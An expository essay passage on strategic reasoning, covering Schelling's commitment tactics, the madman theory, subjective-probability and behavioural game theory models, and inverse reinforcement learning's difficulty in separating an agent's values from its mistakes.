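A threat can influence only someone who is able to hear it, understand it and act on it. Schelling observes that threats often can't control madmen or small children. This can protect them, because a rational opponent has no reason to make threats that can't work. Schelling suggests that a victim of extortion might protect himself by drugging his brain, or by breaking the hand he signs cheques with. He mentions that English law once severely punished people who paid off pirates raiding the coast. Such a law looks cruel to the victims, but pirates have less to gain by threatening people who are afraid to pay. The secret ballot similarly makes it harder to coerce voters, because they can't prove how they voted.

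Schelling had also heard second-hand that patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate a careless attitude to their own injuries, which makes them harder to discipline and better able to coerce others. Some behaviour that looks irrational may therefore serve the agent's aims.

An agent making demands can benefit from being unable to yield. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) recounts an example from a 1956 essay by Schelling. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. Refusing a price of $18,000 would have been foolish before the bet, but it is now rational because the buyer has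 changed his own payoffs.

This tactic can also go wrong. If the seller has already made a similar bet against accepting less than $18,000, there will be no sale, even though both sides would have gained from one. The tactic works only if the other side is free to give way, knows about the commitment and responds to it rationally.

An agent can sometimes make a threat work by taking a risk instead of committing to carry the threat out. History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* quotes the journalist Michael Kinsley's memory of one of Schelling's lectures. Two people stand at the edge of a cliff, chained together at the ankle. If one gives in, the other wins a large prize. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one of them can start dancing closer and closer to the edge. The other may then give in for fear of an accident, even without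 believing that the dancer would jump.

### When a reputation for madness helps

At the well, suppose B demands that A leave and threatens to fight if A refuses. A gets 2 by giving in, 4 by refusing if B backs down, and −200 if they fight. A fight would be ruinous for B too, so a rational B would back down, and A would refuse. But if A thinks there is a probability p that B will fight, refusing is worth 4 − 204p. Giving in is then better if p is above 1 in 102, which is just under one per cent.

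In 1959, the strategist Daniel Ellsberg lectured on "The Political Uses of Madness". *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) describes Ellsberg's argument that a blackmailer can succeed if the opponent thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant it as a warning about how adversaries of the United States might behave, not as advice to American leaders.

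The calculation above assumes that B will leave A in peace if A gives in, but an unstable B might not. Let r be the probability that B fights even after A gives in, so that giving in is worth 2 − 202r. If p is five per cent, refusing is worth −6.2. If r is one per cent, giving in is worth about 0, so A should give in. If r is also five per cent, giving in is worth −8.1, so A should refuse. B therefore has to seem likely to fight if A refuses and much less likely to fight if A complies. Schelling made the same point about nuclear deterrence, arguing that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise to hold back if the enemy complies.

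McManus uses this to work out which kinds of perceived madness should help. She separates leaders whose aims seem extreme from leaders who seem not to weigh consequences, which is roughly the difference between unusual values and faulty thinking. She also asks whether the madness seems limited to certain issues or circumstances or seems to affect everything the leader does. The table shows her predictions and the case she chose for each.

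| | Only in certain situations | In everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Extreme aims, rational calculation** | Helpful: Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis | Harmful: Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush |
| **Decisions that ignore consequences** | Possibly helpful: Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Harmful: Qaddafi against Reagan |

A leader who seems ready to accept any loss for one province makes a credible threat over it, and the other side can hope that giving way will bring peace. If the leader seems to want everything, the other side expects more demands and may prefer to fight before the leader becomes stronger. A leader with violent and random moods may attack whatever the other side does, so the other side has little reason to comply. McManus presents her cases as a check on whether the theory is plausible, because she chose ones in which adversaries seemed to see the leader as her theory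 required, and because other factors also influenced how the crises ended.

### Does seeming mad work?

Richard Nixon gave the *madman theory* its name. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to stop the war, and he expected Ho Chi Minh to be in Paris "in two days begging for peace". History News Network concludes that the theory did not work for Nixon in Vietnam but has worked for some other leaders. Nixon had admired how Khrushchev's reputation for rashness frightened people. But Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in a study that McManus summarizes, found that Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders all failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats.

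Several kinds of research give the theory more support. McManus cites psychological experiments in which displays of anger or emotional volatility helped negotiators win concessions. She also describes a mathematical model of bargaining in which a rational leader can sometimes gain by pretending to be crazy, which the model defines as making unreasonable offers and always taking the most aggressive option. The conclusion depends on this definition, as it does with Fudenberg and Maskin's irrational types. A leader who might attack a compliant opponent as readily as a defiant one would be less likely to win concessions.

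McManus (2019) ran the first statistical test across many cases in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, using news reports to measure how mad leaders seemed to others. A reputation for madness made leaders worse at *general deterrence*, which means discouraging challenges before a crisis begins. During crises it was sometimes harmful too, but it may have helped under certain conditions. She attributes the harm to such leaders' difficulty in promising peace. McManus's correction to the paper fixes a coding error in one variable, the share of capabilities held by one of the two states. The fix changed all the main results, though she says most of the changes do not affect her conclusions.

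News reports are an imperfect guide to whether a reputation for madness causes trouble. Journalists may call a leader mad because he is already in many disputes, which could make his reputation look more harmful than it is. Still, the proposed mechanism makes sense, and McManus (2025), in a talk also titled *Crazy Like a Fox?*, again reports that perceived madness makes threats more credible and promises of peace less so. She says promises lose the most credibility when leaders have very strong reputations for madness.

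A leader who uses the tactic openly also risks being disbelieved. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), an opinion piece about Donald Trump's policy towards Iran, argues that Trump may be doing "openly and regularly" what Nixon did selectively and in secret. If Iran's leaders know the theory, they have a reason to think his apparent irrationality is an act. According to the piece, new military action has followed each claim that peace was near, so they may also doubt his offers of peace.

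### Britain's misjudgement in 1938

British officials had to decide what kind of adversary they faced when Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. In early September 1938, the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, complained that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". His foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, had told an American much the same in August. But after meeting Hitler, Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity in him.

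McManus argues that the officials had never really expected Hitler to ignore consequences. They thought his aims were extreme, but believed, or at least hoped, that they were limited to bringing Germans into one state. In that case, he would probably fight if Britain and France refused his demand, and would probably stop if they accepted it. Britain and France agreed at the end of the month. In March 1939, German troops occupied Prague, which a wish to unite Germans could not explain.

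On this account, Chamberlain misjudged Hitler's values more than his ability to calculate. He could recognize an adversary who weighed costs and benefits as he did, but he could not infer from this what the adversary counted as a benefit. A government that would be content after settling one grievance can easily assume that a calculating opponent would be too. In terms of the threat at the well, the British may have been right that p was high, but they were wrong to think that r was low.

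## Can departures from rationality be estimated instead?

Expedition A's choice at the well has repeatedly depended on a probability, such as the chance that B will share or the chance that B will fight. Game theorists usually try to derive such expectations from assumptions about rationality. A could instead estimate the probability from what it knows about B and similar agents, much as an insurer estimates the chance of a fire. It would then choose the action with the highest expected utility, and B's rationality would matter only if it affected the estimate.

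### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, examined how game theory changes when players reason this way. As Levi (1998) summarizes their view in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, a player should maximize expected utility given her probabilities for the other players' moves, but no standard of rationality determines how she should arrive at those probabilities. Whether the others are rational is a question of fact, like what they want, so she should use all her evidence about how they have behaved and are likely to behave. Rational players who do this need not reach a Nash equilibrium.

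Some of game theory's main distinctions then seem unimportant, including the one between zero-sum games and other games. A player who has a probability for each of her opponent's moves makes the same calculation in both. Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, she plays paper. Kadane and Larkey thought that the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly mattered more than conventional theory suggests. One reason is that repeated play gives a player evidence about her opponent.

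Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that Kadane and Larkey were "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

But a player who has this information can include it in her estimate. Suppose A has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and B has the friendlier ones, and B is 90 per cent sure that A is rational and expects an irrational A to share half the time. B then puts the chance that A will share at 5 per cent. B seizes, because seizing is worth 2.1 and sharing only 0.25. B would also seize if certain that A was rational.

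The disagreement matters more when rationality leaves several actions open. In the second game at the well, common knowledge of rationality rules out neither sharing nor seizing, so A needs another basis for predicting what B will do. Harsanyi hoped that a fuller theory of rational play would always pick out one equilibrium. The theory he published with Reinhard Selten in 1988 favours sharing in this game, because both sides do better that way. His revised theory of 1995 compares equilibria only by how risky they are, and it favours seizing. Since Harsanyi, who made the objection, reached both answers, A can hardly assume that B will reach a particular one.

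The two sides exchanged short replies in the same issue of *Management Science*, and others joined in the next year. In *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Roth and Schoumaker (1983) reconsidered the dispute in light of some empirical results. In an experiment they also published in 1983, pairs of people bargained over lottery tickets, and one person in each pair could win a larger prize than the other. Some had first bargained with an opponent programmed to hold out for equal chances of winning, and others with one programmed to hold out for equal expected winnings. When they later bargained with each other, they tended to keep to the division they had learned. They were all playing the same game, so a prediction based only on its payoffs would have missed the difference between the two groups.

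*Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983) proposed modelling competitors as partly analysing the situation rationally and partly influenced by other things. *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983) argued that researchers often confuse advice about how to play with predictions of how people will play, and that the confusion persists because models are poorly tested. At the well, A needs both advice about what to do and a prediction of what B will do.

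Roger Myerson raised a more serious difficulty in 1991, in a passage that Wang (2011) quotes in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*. If A tries to estimate what B will do by imagining itself in B's position, it runs into the regress that Binmore described, in which each side's estimate depends on the other's. Myerson concluded that A would have to stop estimating B's behaviour separately and solve both sides' problems at once, as game theorists do.

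A can avoid this difficulty if it has watched many agents like B, by counting how often they shared, just as an insurer estimates the risk of fire from records of past fires. Without such a record, A needs a model of how B thinks, and the model has to stop the chain of expectations somewhere.

### Building a probability for one opponent

Adversarial risk analysis is a method for making these estimates. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) divide the analyst's uncertainty into three kinds. *Aleatory uncertainty* is about what will happen once both sides have made their choices. *Epistemic uncertainty* is about the opponent's values, beliefs and resources. *Concept uncertainty* is about how the opponent makes decisions, for instance by looking for an equilibrium or following a rule of thumb.

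Banks and colleagues give the example of a sealed-bid auction for a first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Daphne is bidding against Apollo, and the book is worth $175 to her. She thinks that Apollo regards her as an unsophisticated bidder and expects his chance of winning to rise with the ninth power of his bid. A bidder with that belief does best to bid 90 per cent of what the book is worth to him. Daphne thinks the book is worth between $140 and $200 to Apollo, most likely about $170, so she expects him to bid between $126 and $180, most likely about $153. She can then weigh her chance of winning at each price against the profit she would make. Banks and colleagues give her best bid as $161.67, but with the triangular distribution they assume for Apollo's value, her expected profit is highest at about $156, which gives her a 61 per cent chance of winning.

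Daphne allows for doubt about Apollo's values but assumes that he chooses the best bid given his beliefs. Banks and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for a defender facing an attacker. The defender draws thousands of possible sets of values and beliefs for the attacker, works out the best action for each, and estimates the probability of each action from how often it comes up. She doesn't have to assume that the attacker knows her values or is in equilibrium with her, but every simulated attacker still maximizes expected utility.

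Some models do without even that. Wang mentions one from 2002 in which an attacker strikes each target with a probability proportional to its value to him. An attacker who valued two targets at 3 and 1 would strike the first three-quarters of the time.

Wang responds to Myerson with a procedure called *mirroring*. The analyst imitates her opponent's reasoning, allows for the opponent imitating hers, and looks for a set of probabilities that is consistent with both. She uses her own beliefs, so the two sides don't need to share any. But in an auction with two bidders, according to Banks and colleagues, mirroring gives the same answer as an equilibrium analysis. Myerson's point therefore holds in that case, because following the chain of expectations to the end produces the game-theoretic answer. The two methods give different answers when there are three or more bidders, or when the analyst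 thinks her opponent stops reasoning after a step or two.

### How many steps do people take?

The best-known evidence comes from a number-guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Economists call it a *beauty contest*, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces other readers would find prettiest.

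Suppose players each guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. Two thirds of the average can't be more than 66.7, so no rational player guesses higher than that. If everyone knows this, nobody guesses above 44.4, then nobody above 29.6, and so on down to 0, which is the only equilibrium. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) found that the average first-round guess in this version of the game was about 37, with many guesses clustered around 33 and 22. The best guess would have been about 25. Guesses fell as the same group played further rounds, but a player who assumed common knowledge of rationality and guessed 0 at the start would have done badly.

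*Level-k* models explain the clusters. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others and might pick any number, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess.

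A level-2 player assumes, oddly, that everyone else is at level 1. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, players instead expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The model assumes that the number of steps of reasoning people take follows a Poisson distribution, and an average of about 1.5 steps fits many games. With that average, level-1 players are one and a half times as common as level-0 players, so a level-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to average 50 and 60 per cent to guess 33.3. The overall average is then 40, so she guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2. Lin (2024) has extended the model to games in which players move more than once.

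Both models depend on what the level-0 player does. In the guessing game, it seems natural to assume that such a player picks at random. Suppose A assumes that a level-0 expedition at the well tosses a coin. With the payoffs in the second table, a level-1 expedition then gets 3 on average by seizing and 2.5 by sharing, so it seizes. A level-2 expedition expects this and seizes too, as does every higher level. But if a level-0 expedition follows a custom of sharing water with travellers, every higher level shares. In both cases, the number of steps B takes makes no difference, as long as it takes at least one. A has to know where B's reasoning starts, which it can learn only from experience of people like B.

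### Mistakes that depend on their cost

The clusters in the guessing game suggest people who reason correctly from a false starting point. People also slip, and they seem to slip more often when it costs them little. *Quantal response* models, which the section on security games mentioned briefly, build this in. In the most common version, the *logit* model, the probability that B shares is

P(share) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ[EU(share) − EU(seize)])).

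EU stands for expected utility, and λ measures how sensitive B is to the difference. At λ = 0, B is equally likely to choose either action. As λ grows, B gets closer to always choosing the better action.

Suppose B has the payoffs in the second table and thinks that A is 90 per cent likely to share. Sharing is then worth 4.5 to B and seizing 3.8. If λ is 2, B shares with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80 per cent, and seizes by mistake about 20 per cent of the time. If λ is 5, it makes this mistake only 3 per cent of the time.

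In a *quantal response equilibrium*, both players make mistakes of this kind and correctly anticipate the other's mistakes. This can change the prediction by more than the mistakes alone would. At the well, with λ = 5, there is an equilibrium in which each side shares about 99 per cent of the time. With λ = 2, that equilibrium disappears, because each side's mistakes make sharing less attractive to the other, which then shares less. In the only equilibrium left, each side seizes about 98 per cent of the time.

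A therefore needs a good estimate of λ, but a value of λ is meaningful only for a given scale of payoffs. Dividing Myerson's payoffs by ten did not change what a rational expedition would do. But if B had the original payoffs and λ were still 2, B's 20 per cent chance of seizing by mistake would fall to less than one in a million. In experiments, researchers can measure payoffs in money and estimate λ for that scale. A does not know B's payoffs and has no common unit for expressing them.

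The *Traveler's Dilemma*, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, gives a clear example of mistakes depending on how much agents lose by making them. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a version in which two agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 7. Both receive the lower number, and the agent who chose it receives 4 more. If they tie, each receives 2 more. If both choose 7, they get 9 each, but either could get 10 by choosing 6 instead. The other would then do better by choosing 5, and so on down to 0, where they get 2 each. If it is common knowledge that both agents are rational, both choose 0.

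Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, ran a version of the traveler's dilemma in which two people each claimed between 180 and 300 cents. Both received the lower amount, and if the claims differed, the higher claimant paid a penalty to the lower one. Equilibrium analysis predicts claims of 180 whatever the penalty. When the penalty was 180 cents, nearly 80 per cent of people did claim 180. When it was 5 cents, about the same share claimed 300, and the average claim was 280.

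Quantal response explains the difference. If the other person claims 300, claiming 299 instead of 300 gains 4 cents when the penalty is 5 and 179 cents when it is 180. Someone who fails to undercut in the low-penalty game has therefore made a very small mistake, if it is a mistake at all. Once many people in that game claim 300, claiming 180 is costly because it earns only 185 cents. The same reasoning produced the rational prediction for both games, but the prediction was right about the high-penalty game and wrong by the widest possible margin about the low-penalty one.

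Rationality can still explain some of what people do, but game theorists differ in how much they trust it as a practical guide. In 1998, Ariel Rubinstein ran 41 experiments on students before teaching them the relevant theory. In *Experience from a Course in Game Theory*, he stressed game theory's "limited relevance" for making predictions and giving advice.

### Can quantal response explain anything?

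When a model allows for mistakes, any failed prediction can be explained as a mistake. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in a single game if the errors are unrestricted.

Suppose again that sharing is worth 4.5 to B and seizing 3.8, but that B seizes 90 per cent of the time. A theorist could say that B misjudges the value of seizing, overestimating it by 1 nine times in ten and underestimating it by 9 one time in ten. These errors average zero, so B has no overall bias, yet they lead B to choose the worse action nine times in ten. By changing the errors, the theorist could account for any other frequency. Fudenberg and Maskin's irrational types created the same problem in repeated games.

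Defenders of the model reply that nobody should allow errors like those. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey require that players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that raising an action's payoff makes players more likely to choose it. The logit formula meets both conditions. If B expects sharing to be worth 4.5 and seizing 3.8, the model therefore predicts that B will share more than half the time, and it is wrong if B doesn't. Researchers can also hold λ fixed across several games and use an estimate from one game to predict behavior in the next.

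These restrictions work, but the first comes close to assuming that the agent is roughly rational, at least when one action is much better for it than another. So quantal response is better described as a way of measuring how rational an agent is than as a general account of irrational agents, since it doesn't cover an agent that reliably chooses what is worse for it.

### What 93,460 decisions show

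Most of these models became established on small sets of games that researchers had chosen because they were interesting. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested them on 2,416 generated two-player games with two options per player, in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people in the United States. Each person played 20 different games, with a new partner each time and without seeing any results until the end, so nobody could learn from experience or build a reputation.

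They trained a neural network on the choices and used it to estimate how well any model could hope to do. A model's *completeness* is the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the model also achieves:

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, with random errors and dislike of risk | 82% |
| Level 2, with errors that vary from game to game | 96% |
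| The same, with depth of reasoning also varying | 97% |

An observer who knew only these people's payoffs would therefore have done far better to assume one step of reasoning and some carelessness than to assume equilibrium. The comparison slightly understates how well an assumption of rationality does, because equilibrium also requires that people predict one another correctly. A person can make the best choice given a wrong guess about her partner, and that choice still counts against the theory in the 22 per cent figure. The figure also depends on which games people played, and the researchers deliberately included fewer of the games in which one action is better whatever the other player does.

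The increase from 82 to 96 per cent came largely from letting the size of people's errors vary with the game. Zhu and colleagues used this variation to build an index of game complexity. The index is higher when equilibrium play requires more steps of reasoning and when the options are harder to compare. It also reflects how much the payoffs vary and how unequal they are. In complex games, people's choices responded less to differences in expected payoff.

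A second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people gave the same result. People took longer over games with a higher index and were less sure that they had chosen well, though the correlations were modest (0.23 for time and 0.24 for doubt). An analyst who estimates λ from easy games will therefore expect too few mistakes in hard ones.

The fitted model also suggests that people in an unfamiliar game act as if the other player were much less rational than they are. The average sensitivity to payoffs was 9.28 for people's own choices but only 1.09 for the choices they expected from others.

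All these people could see both players' monetary payoffs in a four-cell table. Zhu and colleagues point out that in real life the outcomes, the other side's intentions and the available strategies may all be unclear. A and B have these problems at the well. If B is an expedition of ordinary people, A can reasonably expect them to reason a step or two and to make more mistakes in confusing situations, but A still has to guess the payoffs B is responding to.

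### Learning about an opponent nobody has studied

If A has no data on agents like B, it can start with a guess about B and correct it over repeated encounters. This works only if A's starting beliefs give some probability to what B is actually doing. Game theorists call this requirement, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993, a *grain of truth*.

Suppose A considers only two possibilities, that B always shares or that B tosses a coin each year to decide whether to share or seize. In fact, B alternates between sharing and seizing. The first time B seizes, A rules out constant sharing and becomes certain that B is tossing a coin. A will then always give B an even chance of sharing, although B is perfectly predictable. If A had initially given alternation a 1 per cent probability and the coin 99 per cent, ten meetings would have raised the probability of alternation to 91 per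 cent.

If A tries to meet the requirement by making a long list of everything B could do, A and B face the same problem as Zambrano's two firms. In the ten-meeting Prisoner's Dilemma, each side might think that the other always shares, always seizes or plays tit-for-tat. The best response to tit-for-tat is to share nine times and seize at the last meeting, which is not on the list. If both sides add that plan, the best response to it is to share eight times and then seize, which isn't on the list either. With ten meetings, the number of plans to add is finite. In an endless game, the list may never include the best responses to the plans on it, so two rational agents that learn about each other may each be doing something the other thought impossible.

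A list that includes every strategy a computer program could follow faces a deeper obstacle. As the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) explains, a program that could perfectly predict another program of equal power would lead to a contradiction, because the other program could predict the prediction and do the opposite. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the problem that year in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* by giving every agent access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about agents that have the same device. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would be self-defeating. An agent that tries to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts it will do therefore gets a random prediction and behaves randomly itself, which avoids the contradiction.

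With this device, they constructed a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that set. An agent with such beliefs can learn to predict the others, even while they are learning about it. But it may still act badly in an unfamiliar environment. If it always takes the action that currently seems best, it may never try the one that would show it was wrong. For example, if A starts out thinking that B would punish any attempt to share, A may seize every year and never find out whether B would.

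An agent can avoid this by using *Thompson sampling*. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it currently thinks each one is, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and his colleagues proved that agents using this method eventually play arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) extends the result and proves convergence for agents that simply respond to their beliefs when they know which game they are repeating.

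These proofs show that agents can learn about each other without assuming rationality at the outset, and that they may end up in something like equilibrium. The proofs do not help with a first meeting. A computer can approximate a reflective oracle to any desired accuracy, but the theorems set no useful limit on how long the learning will take, and A may have only one chance.

If A meets B only once, its choice depends on its starting beliefs about B. Suppose A thinks B may be hopeful and share, may be wary and seize, or may choose at random. If A gives these possibilities equal weight, the chance that B will share is 50 per cent, and A should seize. If it gives the hopeful version 60 per cent and the others 20 per cent each, the chance is 70 per cent, and A should share. Studies of people can help A choose between these weights if it has reason to think B reasons as people do. Otherwise,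 A can only work out how much it would lose by choosing the wrong ones. It loses 0.5 on average if it shares when the chance is really 50 per cent, and 0.1 if it seizes when the chance is really 70 per cent. But if the payoff for sharing with a B that seizes were −50, A would lose 25.5 on average by sharing mistakenly.

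## Can an observer tell unusual values from poor reasoning?

Suppose a chess player has lost fifty games in a row. She may be trying to win but playing badly. She may be trying to lose, perhaps to flatter her opponents, and doing it well. Or she may not care about the result and just be moving the pieces to pass the time. Her results fit all three explanations, but a teacher who wanted to help her would act differently in each case.

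An observer can learn more from a chess player's moves than from her results. When an opponent leaves a queen undefended, a weak player who wants to win will often take it, while a skilled player who wants to lose will leave it alone. But this only helps if the player is reasonably good at pursuing whatever she wants, because a player who wanted to win but mistook every good move for a bad one would also leave the queen alone. Expedition A has the same difficulty if it tries to work out afterwards why B seized the well.

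### One pattern of behaviour, many explanations

Machine learning researchers call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. They try to infer an agent's *reward function*, the equivalent of a utility function, from its behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two hoped to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for training machines. Most methods assume that the agent acts optimally or makes only random errors.

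Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent without assuming that the agent is roughly rational. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. Even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, any reward function fits the behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always do what the agent does.

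Suppose that B always shares the well, and that rewards run from −1 to 1. Here are four explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for sharing | Reward for seizing | How B chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximizer | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Perfect minimizer | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| No values | 0 | 0 | Shares whatever the rewards are |
| Overcautious | 0.5 | 1 | Wants the higher reward, but wrongly expects a fight if it seizes |

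All four explanations predict that B will share, so A can use any of them to decide what to do at the well. But if A wants to help B, the right choice depends on which explanation is true. A should share with the maximizer and leave the whole well to the minimizer or the overcautious B. If B has no values, nothing A does will make B better or worse off.

A mistake could harm B badly. If A arranges for B to share and B's true rewards are −1 for sharing and 1 for seizing, B loses 2, the most it could lose. Arranging for B to have the well is just as bad if the rewards are the other way round. A can limit the worst expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin to choose. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that, in general, a helper that assumes nothing about the planner can't guarantee a worst expected loss below half the maximum.

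Researchers already knew about less serious ambiguities, such as the scale of B's rewards. Other ambiguities disappear if an observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. Watching B longer does not resolve the ambiguity about rationality, because the observer in this argument already knows everything B would do.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for B's real planner and reward function has 10,000 characters. A few more characters will apply the planner to the reward function, which gives a program for B's behaviour. A few more will define a reward of 1 for doing whatever that program does and 0 for anything else,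 and add a planner that picks the higher reward. The result is the perfect maximizer, and its program is barely longer than the one for the real B. It may be much shorter if there is a shorter way to describe B's behaviour. The "no values" explanation is equally easy to construct. Reversing the signs in the planner and the reward function of any explanation gives a minimizer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person's values is more complex than these trivial ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer with a complete record of the prices people would pay still could not tell from it how much of each price came from what they wanted and how much from the digits. A sensible account has to make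 that separation for every bias, and people disagree about how. Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and a person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

Simplicity might still help, because B's behaviour may really come from separate values and plans. The shortest program that produces the behaviour might then contain those values and plans as separate parts, and an observer looking for short programs would come across them. The observer would still have to work out which parts were the values.

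A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows why this is hard. Only one possible pair of cards would let Bob beat Alice, but he has been betting very confidently. She matches his bet. This makes sense if she wants money and judges her chances from the cards, but also if she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. An observer who could read the steps of her reasoning might see whether she had judged her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But to read those steps in her brain, the observer would first have to work out what its parts represent.

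People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, include beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, someone who says that the chess player is simply weak may be assuming that few people try hard to lose. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report a similar need in research on programs that model their opponents, where existing methods often rely on restrictive assumptions that require some knowledge of the opponent.

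### Learning an agent's mistakes from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late after several sleepless nights. An observer who assumed that she had planned well might conclude that she likes losing sleep. Knowing that people underestimate how long tasks take would prevent this mistake. But observers rarely know which biases a person has, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn them from behaviour.

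They simulated agents moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations, and half of all the agents also made random errors. A neural network learned to imitate how the agents planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards. They then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards:

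| What the method assumed or knew | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent plans perfectly apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| The true rewards in some of the grids | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to rational, with its biases still to be learned | 86.4% |
| Nothing about how rational the agent is | 2.6% |

The method that assumed nothing about rationality was almost useless for finding out what the agents wanted, but it predicted their moves best. In new grids, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, while the other methods in the table predicted between 59.8 and 63.6 per cent. An observer who judged theories of B's values only by their predictions could therefore choose a very bad one.

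Learning the biases helped, but using a neural network reduced performance. For agents that planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the learning methods. The exact planner did badly when agents did not plan as it assumed, and recovered only 8.7 per cent when otherwise perfect planners made random errors. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between learning from data and using what psychologists know about human biases. All the agents were simulated, so the experiment does not show how well the methods work on people.

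Mistakes can make values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational agent avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from its path which one it prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the observer can infer its preference only by knowing that it is an optimist.

### When the model of the planner is slightly wrong

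Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that an observer who knows roughly how an agent plans is not, in general, guaranteed to get its values even roughly right. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all the agent's possible policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts future rewards, or about how actions affect the environment, no standard method can guarantee an error below 0.5.

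For example, suppose B borrows 1,000 barrels of water and has to return 1,052 next season. If B values a barrel next season at 0.95 of a barrel now, the repayment is worth 999.4 barrels to B now, so the loan leaves B 0.6 barrels ahead. An observer who thinks B uses a rate of 0.96 will value the repayment at about 1,010 barrels, which makes the loan look like a loss. If the observer assumes B is rational, it will conclude that B must value something else about the deal, such as the lender's friendship. That conclusion would be wrong if B cares only about water.

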